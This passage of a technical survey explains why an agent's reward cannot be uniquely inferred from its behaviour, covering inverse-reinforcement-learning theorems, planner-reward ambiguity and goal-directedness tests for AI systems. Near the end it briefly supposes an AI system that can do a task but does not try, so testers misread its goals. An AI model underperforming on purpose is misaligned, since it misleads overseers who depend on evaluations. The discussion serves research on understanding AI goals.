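An experimenter who controls the environment can decide which options are open, and can use this to measure how much the agent values each outcome. The scale is arbitrary, so let the worst outcome be worth 0 and the best 1. To measure an outcome in between, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The lottery is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If the agent takes the certain outcome, it values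 that outcome at p or more, and if it takes the lottery, at p or less. Each offer can halve the range of possible values. For an outcome worth 0.7, the first five offers go like this:

| Offer | p | Agent takes | Value lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | certain outcome | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | lottery | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | certain outcome | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | certain outcome | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
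| 5 | 0.71875 | lottery | 0.6875 and 0.71875 |

Ten choices narrow the range to 1/1,024, or about 0.001. This works even if the agent makes no mistakes. Watching an optimal agent take the best of three rooms revealed nothing about the other two, but its choices between lotteries reveal how strongly it prefers one outcome to another.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general method. Their observer can give a fixed set of states any dynamics, and sees the agent's complete optimal policy in each resulting environment. The reward depends only on the state. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The agent settles in the state it prefers. The observer then pairs up the preferred states in a new environment, and repeats this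 until only the best state is left. A similar procedure finds the worst state. The observer then makes it impossible to leave the best and worst states, and in every other state gives the agent a choice between staying there and taking a lottery over those two. Both choices are permanent, so the discount factor affects them equally and the observer doesn't need to know its value.

Each new environment halves the range for all the remaining states at once. The number of environments needed therefore grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the desired precision. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001, about 30 environments are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and ten for the halvings.

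Even this method cannot rule out a constant reward, which fits any behaviour, so Amin and Singh guarantee the right answer only for agents whose reward isn't constant.

Few observers can choose the dynamics so freely, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only put up walls in a maze. In their example, the agent always takes a shortest route to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also like a square y and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. Changing the walls can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the new walls put x 11 steps away and y 4 steps away, and the agent goes to y and stays there. If its discount factor is 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8^7, or about 21%, of what x is worth, because x is seven steps further away.

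They also tested the approach in simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best method they tried was wrong by more than 5 on the worst-estimated square. That error was 0.27 after 25 mazes, each selected to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. After 25 randomly generated mazes it was 0.97, nearly the difference between a square worth 1 and one worth nothing.

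### Two environments or two discounts

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask what an observer can learn from just two environments. Their agent earns a bonus for unpredictable choices, and its reward may depend on the action as well as the state. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. One number per state therefore remains undetermined, which is why potential shaping can change the reward without changing the policy.

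The changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone depend on the dynamics and the discount. If two agents have the same reward but different discounts, a change goes unnoticed only if it leaves the behaviour of both alone. Take the two-state environment with its actions stay and switch, and suppose one agent has a discount of 0.5 and the other 0.9. Someone secretly adds an amount to each of the four rewards. The first agent's behaviour stays the same only if these amounts have the form w(s) − 0.5w(s′), where s′ is the state that the action leads to and w is any function of the state. For the second agent, the same amounts must also have the form u(s) − 0.9u(s′). Then

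staying in either state: 0.5w(s) = 0.1u(s), so u(s) = 5w(s)

switching in A: w(A) − 0.5w(B) = 5w(A) − 4.5w(B), so w(A) = w(B)

All four amounts are therefore equal. An observer who sees both policies can recover the whole reward except for an added constant.

Cao and colleagues prove this for any two environments that differ enough in their dynamics or discounts. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates that the observer can't identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same result. The theorem also allows for no reward fitting both policies, which would mean that the agents don't share a reward or that the observer has the wrong model of how they choose.

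Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that is easier to check. For each action a, write the two matrices

I − γ1P1_a and I − γ2P2_a

side by side, where P1_a and P2_a hold the dynamics of the two environments and γ1 and γ2 are the discounts. Then stack the results for all the actions. The rank of the stacked matrix is the number of independent equations it contains. There are 2n unknowns, one value for each state in each environment, and one degree of freedom always remains because of the added constant. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In the two-state example, the rank is 3, as required.

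Ordinary differences between environments can be enough to satisfy the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. The condition also held for a grid of 100 squares in which a random step replaced the agent's chosen move 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other.

However, many real environments contain something that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward then cannot be identified, even up to a constant, however many environments the agent is observed in. For example, a trading program's reward might include a bonus for high share prices, separate from its profits. As long as its trades are too small to move prices, it gets the same bonus whatever it does, so it behaves exactly like a program without the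 bonus. The ambiguity is harmless until the program manages enough money to push prices up.

An observer can sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when watching an agent in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with wind, which the agent can't influence, observations under four wind patterns were enough to predict optimal behaviour under others, although the recovered reward was wrong. They found the same in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The rank was 552, below the 799 required to identify the reward, but observations from two fairly stable economies were enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a much more volatile one.

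### Assumptions about the reward

An observer with only one environment can instead make an assumption about the reward, commonly that it depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the agent's moves always work, this assumption identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked directly if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and indirectly if a chain of such links connects them.

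A simple building can fail this test. Suppose every step from the corridor leads into room A or room B, and every step from a room leads back to the corridor. The rooms are linked with each other but not with the corridor. With a discount of 0.5, adding 1 to the corridor's reward and subtracting 2 from each room's leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, because the changes cancel over each visit to the corridor and then a room (1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0). The observer can find out that the robot prefers A to B, but not whether it likes being in rooms at all, which would matter if the robot were later allowed to stay in one.

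The state-only assumption is sometimes testable. In the two-state environment, the difference in value between A and B determines the choice in both states, so an agent that switches 73% of the time in A must switch 27% of the time in B. If an agent switches 60% of the time in both, no state-only reward can explain its behaviour.

Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because a very different kind of reward always fits as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability. An agent with this reward gains nothing from where its actions lead. The agent that switches 73% of the time in A and 27% in B could have either kind of reward. If someone disconnects the switch in A, the agent will use it half the time if its reward is state-only, since both actions now do the same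 thing, but still 73% of the time if its reward is logarithmic.

The same paper shows that the logarithmic reward is good enough for comparing policies as long as the dynamics and discount stay the same. For other purposes, it recommends fixing the average reward in each state, ideally with outside evidence. In medicine, for example, that evidence could come from records of how patients fared under standard care.

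State-only rewards are also central to adversarial IRL, a popular method that trains a classifier to tell an expert's moves from a program's. Kang shows that it recovers the reward if the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, shaping again makes the reward ambiguous.

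Another common assumption is that the reward is sparse, meaning that most states have zero reward. In the first of Amin and Singh's mazes, this assumption favours the explanation that the agent wants only x, which is simpler but wrong if the agent also likes y. Amin and Singh enforced sparsity with a penalty on the size of the reward. When they set the penalty to about 1, their program began to return a reward of zero everywhere, even after many mazes. At half that strength or less, the exact setting made little difference.

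An observer can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known quantities. Rolland and colleagues tried this with the investing firm, using its sales, remaining capital and new investment. They recovered the exact weights of 1, 1 and −1, although productivity in the model changes regardless of what the firm does. This was possible because the assumption excludes firms that value high productivity for its own sake, which no amount of observed behaviour could have ruled out.

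Economists rely on assumptions of this kind when they forecast the effects of an untried policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Past tax rates varied too little to show what a cut would do, so the researchers estimated drivers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast depends heavily on the assumed form of the preferences, because many other forms would also fit the behaviour seen under a single tax regime.

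Knowing that the reward stays the same over time also helps if the agent has a deadline. Suppose the agent in the two-state environment has two steps left, and nothing counts afterwards. On the last step only the immediate rewards matter, so its choices reveal how the two actions compare within each state. On the step before, it also considers which state it will be in for the last step. The observer can subtract the part already known and learn how state A compares with state B. The agent's choices on the two steps together determine the reward up to a constant.

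Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If the agent's moves always work, and it can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, then d + 1 steps are enough. But the observer must see many runs and know what each final state is worth to the agent.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to change occasionally. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes.

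The true number of goal changes may be larger, and the algorithm would report a gradual drift as a few sudden jumps. It dates each change as early as the behaviour allows, so the real change may have come later. If the observer misses a change in the environment, such as a newly locked door, the algorithm may report a change in the agent's goal instead.

### Wrong assumptions about the environment

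All these methods use the observer's account of the environment, and an error in it can go unnoticed. Suppose a certain outcome is worth 0.6 to the agent. The observer offers it against a lottery that they believe has p = 0.7, but the true probability is 0.5. The agent knows the true odds and takes the certain outcome, and the observer wrongly concludes that it is worth at least 0.7. (If the agent were the one with the wrong odds, the observer could be misled in the same way.)

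Further offers within the range don't reveal the mistake. Even if the observer has every later probability right, the agent will take the lottery each time, since p is always above 0.7. After nine more offers, the observer is left with a range from 0.7 to about 0.7006, which nothing the agent did contradicts but which doesn't contain the true value. The observer could have caught the error by making an offer outside the range. At p = 0.65, for example, they would expect the agent to take the certain outcome, but it would take the lottery.

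Assuming the wrong discount can cause similar errors. In the maze where the agent chose y over x, suppose y is worth 30% of x and the agent's discount is 0.8. An observer who assumes 0.95 will conclude that y is worth at least 0.95^7, or about 70%, of x.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an error as harmless if an observer with unlimited data always infers a reward equivalent to the true one, for example one that ranks all policies the same way. They prove that an error is harmless only if it has the same effect on behaviour as replacing the reward with an equivalent one. Being wrong about β, the strength of a Boltzmann-rational agent's preference for better actions, is harmless because it only rescales the reward.

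Inference fails this standard if the observer assumes the wrong discount and the agent's actions affect what happens, because rewards that differ only by shaping can rank policies differently under the assumed discount. Judging the inferred rewards under the true discount doesn't help, because the rewards that the observer can't tell apart then rank policies differently.

Errors about the dynamics, however small, can cause the same failure. In the earlier example of the red and blue lights, the agent with rewards of −99 and 101 avoids the action when red comes up 51% of the time. An observer who believes the chances are equal will wrongly conclude that the action's average reward would be negative at equal chances.

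In the lottery method, by contrast, all values lie between 0 and 1, and an error of 0.01 in one probability shifts the observer's bound by only 0.01. The observer's tolerance for error therefore depends on how extreme they think the agent's rewards might be.

Observers usually have to estimate the dynamics from data, which makes the rank condition less reliable. Two estimates of the same environment would differ slightly by chance, so the stacked matrix could pass the test even though the second environment added nothing. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another independent equation, to exceed a safety margin. With five actions and discounts of at most 0.9, that margin is about 2.8 times the largest error in the estimated dynamics. Reducing that error to a tenth takes about a hundred times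 as much data.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano et al., 2020) addresses the case where a program learns from an expert whose environment differs from its own. Earlier experiments had shown that such differences can make the program perform badly. The paper's method allows for the mismatch during learning, and it performed better under mismatch than standard IRL across a range of tests. But the tests measured how well the program did the task, and a program can do a task well with a reward that differs from the expert's.

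## Theorems for agents of unknown rationality

The calculation for the delivery robot relied on knowing how often the robot did what its goal called for. The theorems about one or several environments similarly assumed that the agent was optimal or made mistakes of a known kind. An observer of an unfamiliar agent may have no such knowledge, and must then infer from the same behaviour both what the agent wants and how good it is at getting it.

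### A policy as planner and reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the agent's policy π when p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, so watching for longer would add no information.

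Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy under some planner. The proof uses a planner that returns the same policy π for every reward function. Since it returns π for any given reward function R, the planner and R together fit π. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only planners that could not produce it under any reward function.

In Bayes' rule, the gap appears in the likelihood:

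P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

This has no value until the observer decides how probable each planner is. For the robot, the figures of 0.9 and 0.1 gave one planner all the probability. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the theorem to David Hume's principle that one cannot deduce how things ought to be from how they are without a further premise.

### Pairs that always fit

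Suppose the robot would go to room A on every trip, wherever the charger is and whichever doors are open. Armstrong and Mindermann give a recipe for three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. For the robot they look like this:

| Planner | Reward | The robot on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy for any reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and goes to A anyway |
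| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for setting off to A, 0 for any other action | Wants only to do exactly what it does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for setting off to A, 0 for any other action | Hates everything it does and always picks the worst option |

The third pair is the double negative of the second, and every pair has one. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward R as −R, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so both pairs produce the same behaviour. If a competent robot that wants to be in room A fits the observed behaviour, so does a robot that wants to stay out of room A and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve that goal.

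In the first section's table, "reach room A" had a probability of 0.89 after three trips. If we add the double negative of each of the three goals and give all six hypotheses the same prior, "reach room A, competently" and "avoid room A, perversely" each have a probability of 0.445 after the same trips, and nothing the robot could do would separate them.

The ambiguity becomes harmful when someone separates the reward from the planner. If engineers fixed the perverse robot's planning and left its goal alone, it would never enter room A again. If they copied the inferred reward into a better machine, that machine would never enter room A either.

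### Why more environments do not help

Moving the charger and unlocking room B distinguished three goals, and two environments with different dynamics can be enough to identify a reward up to a constant. Both results require a known planner. If the planner is unknown, the observer can treat the environment as part of the state, so that "room B open, charger in C" is one state and "room B locked, charger in A" is another. The agent's behaviour in all environments is then a single policy, and the degenerate pairs can be constructed for it in the same way as before. The indifferent planner returns whatever the agent does in each environment, and the greedy robot has a reward of 1 for doing it.

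The observer still learns from changing the environment that the robot's destination doesn't depend on the charger, and any account of the robot has to reproduce that fact. But the observer can't tell from this whether the robot goes to A because of what it wants or because of how it plans.

### The cost of acting on the wrong reward

Suppose a new machine will make the next ten deliveries in the robot's place, and two goals remain possible. Under the first, each delivery to room A is worth 1 point and any other delivery is worth 0. Under the second, these values are reversed. If the machine makes k deliveries to room A, it misses 10 − k points under the first goal and k under the second. Any machine therefore misses at least 5 points under one of the goals, and none can miss more than 10.

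The points a policy misses are called its regret. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the general theorem for a system that observes its reward only through a signal that may have unknown corruption. Every reward function R with values between 0 and 1 has an opposite, 1 − R, and a policy's totals under the two always add up to the number of steps, so a policy that does well under one must do badly under the other. If both remain possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to goal inference, with the unknown planner in place of the unknown corruption.

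The bound describes the worst case. In the example, an observer who assigned the second goal a probability of 1% would send all ten deliveries to room A and expect to miss 0.1 points.

### Simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple hypotheses, doesn't solve the problem of the degenerate pairs. Scientists usually use this rule against contrived hypotheses, and the degenerate pairs look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

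The argument has two steps. First, a program for any fitting pair needs only a little extra code to produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward. Second, a little more code turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner is the policy with an instruction to ignore the input. The greedy planner needs a loop that compares actions, and its reward needs a check of whether an action is the one the policy chooses. Together, these operations add at most some fixed number of bits, c, to the length of a program. If the shortest fitting pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 100, then none of the three degenerate pairs takes more than 10,100. The same reasoning shows that the shortest programs for a pair and its double negative differ in length by at most c bits.

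The size of c depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the pair we want is the single symbol 0 and all others are enormously long, so the theorem covers only languages that express the basic operations briefly. In the NIPS reviews of the submitted version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer asked for an upper limit on the constant, because the number of pairs that count as "simple" grows exponentially with it. This matters for a Bayesian because a pair within c of the minimum may still be far less probable than the simplest pair. A common simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability with every extra bit, so a pair that is 100 bits longer starts out about 10^30 times less probable.

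Adding other conditions doesn't obviously help. Each degenerate pair has one trivial half, so limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails to rule out at least one of them. If the two halves must be about equally complex, one can meet that condition by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time. The indifferent planner passes easily because it only runs the policy once. The greedy planner is slower because it checks every action, but it also passes if planners can read the reward's code and take a shortcut.

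### Is the reasonable pair more complex?

The degenerate pairs have close to the minimum complexity, but they would be simpler than the pair that people find reasonable only if that pair's complexity is well above the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, and label this claim a conjecture.

Their first argument is that a reasonable pair has to specify human biases in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to reproduce the exact size of each effect. Their second argument is that judgements of rationality vary. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently. In another, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. So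 even someone who knew the policy would need extra information to settle on one pair. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

The first argument shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but so is the policy. The simplicity prior would favour a different pair only if that pair produced the same behaviour with a shorter description. For example, a chess program might search eight moves ahead for the best material score. A table of its moves in every position would be astronomically long, and the shortest description of its policy is probably the search and the score. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so each would contain the search and the score plus some extra description. In this case the reasonable pair is probably shorter, and if it were 20 bits shorter, it would be about a million times more probable under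 the simplicity prior.

If people were like the chess program, Occam's razor would favour the reasonable pair over the three degenerate ones. The best reply is that the reasonable pair yields both the policy and a record of how far each action falls short of the best one. The shortest description of both must be longer than the shortest description of the policy alone, unless there is a short way to compute people's mistakes from their behaviour. Nobody has found one, which is some evidence that none exists. A NIPS reviewer had called the assumption that none exists unjustified, but accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's reply and raised the paper's score.

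The double negative doesn't depend on the conjecture, since its length is within c of the reasonable pair's regardless. Simplicity works well enough in physics, where two cancelling minus signs can also be added to any theory, because both versions make the same predictions and we rarely need to use one half of the theory without the other. The minus signs also take a few bits to write, which usually favours the plain version, but it isn't always clear which version is plain. A program can maximise closeness to room A or minimise distance from it, and the theorem doesn't determine which is shorter.

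### Christiano's easy problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without the theorems. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), he imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considered it far from solved.

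Christiano argued that a machine needs more than predictive accuracy, the usual standard for models in machine learning, if it is to use an inferred goal to do better than the person it learned from. A perfectly accurate model of a person allows a machine to imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better, the machine needs a way to distinguish the mistakes from the rest of the behaviour. Predictive accuracy doesn't provide one, because an accurate model has to predict the mistakes too. Christiano therefore called the model of error "the main affair", and he doubted that writing one down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

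He made an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people are roughly rational and a simple account of their errors is about right. He did not extend it to tasks such as designing a city or running a company. He also didn't expect a principled theory of what the brain optimises to help, because the brain most likely optimises something like reproductive success, which isn't what most people mean by what they want.

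### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call a belief a normative assumption if it is about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, and the observer can't derive it from behaviour. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions.

Ruling out the three degenerate pairs individually would take about two bits of information. That would leave hybrids, such as the one that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others, and an observer who excluded these one at a time might end up specifying the answer themselves. A good assumption needs to be general, but it can still be short. For example, a program could scan an agent's code for a component that takes a history and returns a number, and another that uses that number to choose actions. If it found both, it would report the first as the agent's reward. The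 program might be only a few pages long and still correctly report a reward that is a million pages long. It would fail on deliberately obscure code and find nothing in a human brain.

This assumption uses more than behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann give a case in which that is necessary. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his manner that he will win. These two possible rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If her decisions come from a program, reading it could show which reward she has. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, while the other would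 estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. The reader would still have to assume that a variable named "card estimate" really is an estimate based on the cards.

We could also watch Alice on a night when she knows Bob's hand. That would work because we would assume she plans sensibly in both games.

### Planners learned from data

If the planner is unknown, one option is to learn it too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with a neural network in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their opening example is a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline. An observer who ignores the common tendency to underestimate such tasks might conclude that the student likes working late at night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft, believing that the student would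 enjoy writing it again.

One approach assumes that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough to identify the agent's reward, because its behaviour is equally consistent with always minimising the opposite reward. The approach therefore also needs to assume either that the observer knows the agent's reward in some of the tasks, or that the agent is close to optimal. In the second case, the neural network that models the agent's planning first learns to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusts to the agent's behaviour.

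They tested these ideas on simulated agents in 14-by-14 mazes, each with rewards or penalties on seven squares. The twelve agents included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, and half of the twelve also acted with random noise. The table gives results for the optimal agent. The first column of figures shows the share of the maximum reward that a machine would earn by planning for the inferred reward. The second shows how accurately the network predicted the agent's moves after the walls had changed.

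| Method | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume it is Boltzmann-rational | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner where rewards are known | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last method predicted best and learned almost nothing about the goal. This is what Christiano's argument would lead one to expect, and the predictions were for new mazes, so success in changed environments was no sign of a correct reward either. (Several moves are often equally good, which keeps all the accuracies low.)

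Averaged over all twelve agents, the method with some known rewards earned 89.5% and the one that started from an optimal planner earned 86.4%. Assuming an optimal agent earned 67.0%, and assuming a Boltzmann-rational one earned 79.7%. So a modest assumption was enough to make learning work, and it did better than a rigid one. But the network was an imperfect planner, which lowered its scores. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact model of optimal planning, they got 98.1% from the optimal agent's behaviour. The exact model was brittle, though, and earned only 8.7% with the Boltzmann-rational agent, while the network that had learned from known rewards earned 91.4%.

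### How wrong the planner can be

Whether an observer assumes a model of the agent's planner or learns one, the model will rarely be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof constructs an agent that differs from the assumed one at exactly the actions in the observer's data, which would be very unlikely in practice.

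Hong and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. It assumes that if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, raising that reward further never makes the action more likely again. Under a precise version of this condition, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the error in the planner, so halving the planner's error halves the bound. The condition holds for many natural biases, though the researchers found a simple navigation task in which it fails.

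The encouraging result assumes that the data would identify a single reward if the planner were correct. Skalse objects that this is false in most real cases, and that two rewards can be numerically similar but favour very different things. The theorem helps an observer who already has a nearly correct planner and a reward with a few known components, but it gives no way to find out how close to correct the planner is.

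### Mistakes that reveal a goal

Irrationality can also help the observer, if they know what form it takes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not they care about speed, so the observer can't infer that preference from the manoeuvre. A short-sighted driver overtakes if they like speed and merges if they don't, so their choice shows whether they care about speed.

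Chan and colleagues simulated this case with four possible rewards, so an observer needed two bits of information to identify the right one. Drivers who looked seven steps ahead revealed less than a hundredth of a bit, while those who looked only three steps ahead revealed about one bit, enough to halve the number of candidates. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while the behaviour of some irrational agent identifies it completely. This resembles the earlier result that a Boltzmann-rational agent reveals more than an optimal one.

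Simulations in small random environments with 64 possible rewards tested eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths. With enough data, every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses made the agent more informative than a rational one at one or more strengths. These gains were small compared with the damage from a wrong assumption about the agent's rationality. An observer who treated a biased agent as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one who simply kept the prior. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to avoid this. For short-sighted agents, assuming a slightly different type of short-sightedness was often enough too.

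Chan and colleagues knew the biases because they had programmed them. They point out that with real people, an experimenter has no independent record of the true reward to check a theory of the biases against.

### From people to trained AI systems

The proofs apply to any agent with a policy, including a trained AI system, so the three degenerate pairs and the double negative fit its policy too. But nearly all the evidence for the conjecture about complexity is about people. An AI system that contains an explicit search and an explicit score may well resemble the chess program. For a neural network, it is not known whether the shortest description of its behaviour divides into a goal and a planner at all.

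Observers can also give an AI system tasks with a stated goal, as often as they like, and measure how well it does, an advantage that Chan and colleagues lacked with people. This resembles Shah and colleagues' assumption that the observer knows some of the rewards. If the delivery robot finds the charger whenever someone tells it to, it is much less likely that the robot wants the charger on every trip but is too incompetent to find it.

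*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) turns such measurements into a score. Testers measure each ability that a task requires separately, then work out how well the system could do if it used those abilities fully. The system scores 1 if it does that well, 0 if it does only as well as chance, and less than 0 if it does worse than chance. For example, a system that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower from them, but it can still score 1 by doing the best it can. A score above 1 would mean that the testers had underestimated its abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also starts with capability tests, because an agent that keeps failing may be unable to succeed. It then changes the environment and examines the agent's internal activity.

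These tests also require the normative assumption that the system adopts the goal the testers state. A system that wanted the opposite of every instruction, and always achieved the opposite of what it wanted, would get the same scores. This is unlikely, because training would have had to produce two faults that cancel exactly in every task. A more plausible case is a system that can do a task but doesn't try. Its low score would look like a lack of ability, so the observer would wrongly attribute it to the planner instead of the goal.

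A high score is harder to explain away, but it is evidence only about the kind of task the testers set. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and the same may be true of AI systems. A system that plans well when following instructions may plan better or worse when pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and an observer would need to know which before inferring that goal from its behaviour.

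## Theorems for agents whose beliefs are unknown

An observer who doesn't know what an agent believes can misread its goals, even if the agent plans perfectly. Suppose the delivery robot can try only one of two rooms, A or C, and picks the one with the higher score, which is the room's value times the probability that its door is open. It goes to A. The robot may value A at 1 and C at 2, but believe that A is open with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.4, so that A scores 0.9 and C scores 0.8. Or it may be sure that both doors are open and value A slightly more. If somebody then tells the robot that both doors are open, it will switch to C in the first case but keep going to A in the second.

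The observer may understand the building perfectly here, unlike in the earlier cases, where the observer had the wrong dynamics or discount. But the robot acts on its world model, its own representation of how the environment works, which the observer can't see.

### Any behaviour fits some belief and goal

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of Dennett's idea and puts no limits on what the agent may believe. At every step, a system receives a sensor value and produces an action. The observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of sensor values. To attribute a mental state to the system, the observer describes an imaginary environment that responds to actions with sensor values and sometimes with a success signal, which the system can't see. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would be more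 likely to produce at least one success in that environment. The imaginary environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants, and need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because an observer can suppose an environment in which success is impossible and all behaviour is therefore equally good. Requiring that the system's behaviour be the only optimal one excludes such trivial cases, but McGregor and colleagues prove that only systems that act partly at random are then left without a permissible attribution. For any other system, the observer can suppose an environment where any departure from its actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. This is contrived in a similar way to Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner, which is paired with a reward for doing exactly what the agent does. But here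 the agent is fully rational and only its beliefs are strange, so assuming a rational planner doesn't remove the problem.

A more sensible attribution can also be wrong about beliefs. Suppose an agent's first step succeeds with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, the agent lands in environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, the agent lands in Y, where action B would bring its first. The agent's sensors can't distinguish X from Y. If it wants at least one success, it will choose B, because A works only in X, where it has already succeeded. An observer who thought the agent wanted to succeed on the second step would infer that it considered Y at least as likely as X, although it knows X is nine times as likely. McGregor and colleagues use the term value-laden filtering for the corresponding rule, which updates the attributed beliefs on what the agent senses and also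 as if it had learned that it had not yet succeeded.

The framework gives no way to rank the permissible attributions, which McGregor and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They suspect that limits on an agent's memory or computation might provide a ranking. A trained AI system has probably learned something true about its training environment, which restricts the attributions more directly.

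### Two world models and the same data

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make that restriction precise. They represent the agent's world model as a structural causal model, a list of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from other variables and hidden factors. The variables include the agent's decision, anything it sees before deciding, and its utility, a measure of success between 0 and 1. The agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model. The central assumption, called grounding, is that the model gives correct probabilities for all the variables after every possible decision in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions there and their results, including the utility, and therefore knows the goal and is uncertain only about the world model.

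The main example is a medical AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, and on the patient's type. There are five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. The table shows two world models the system might have, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one.

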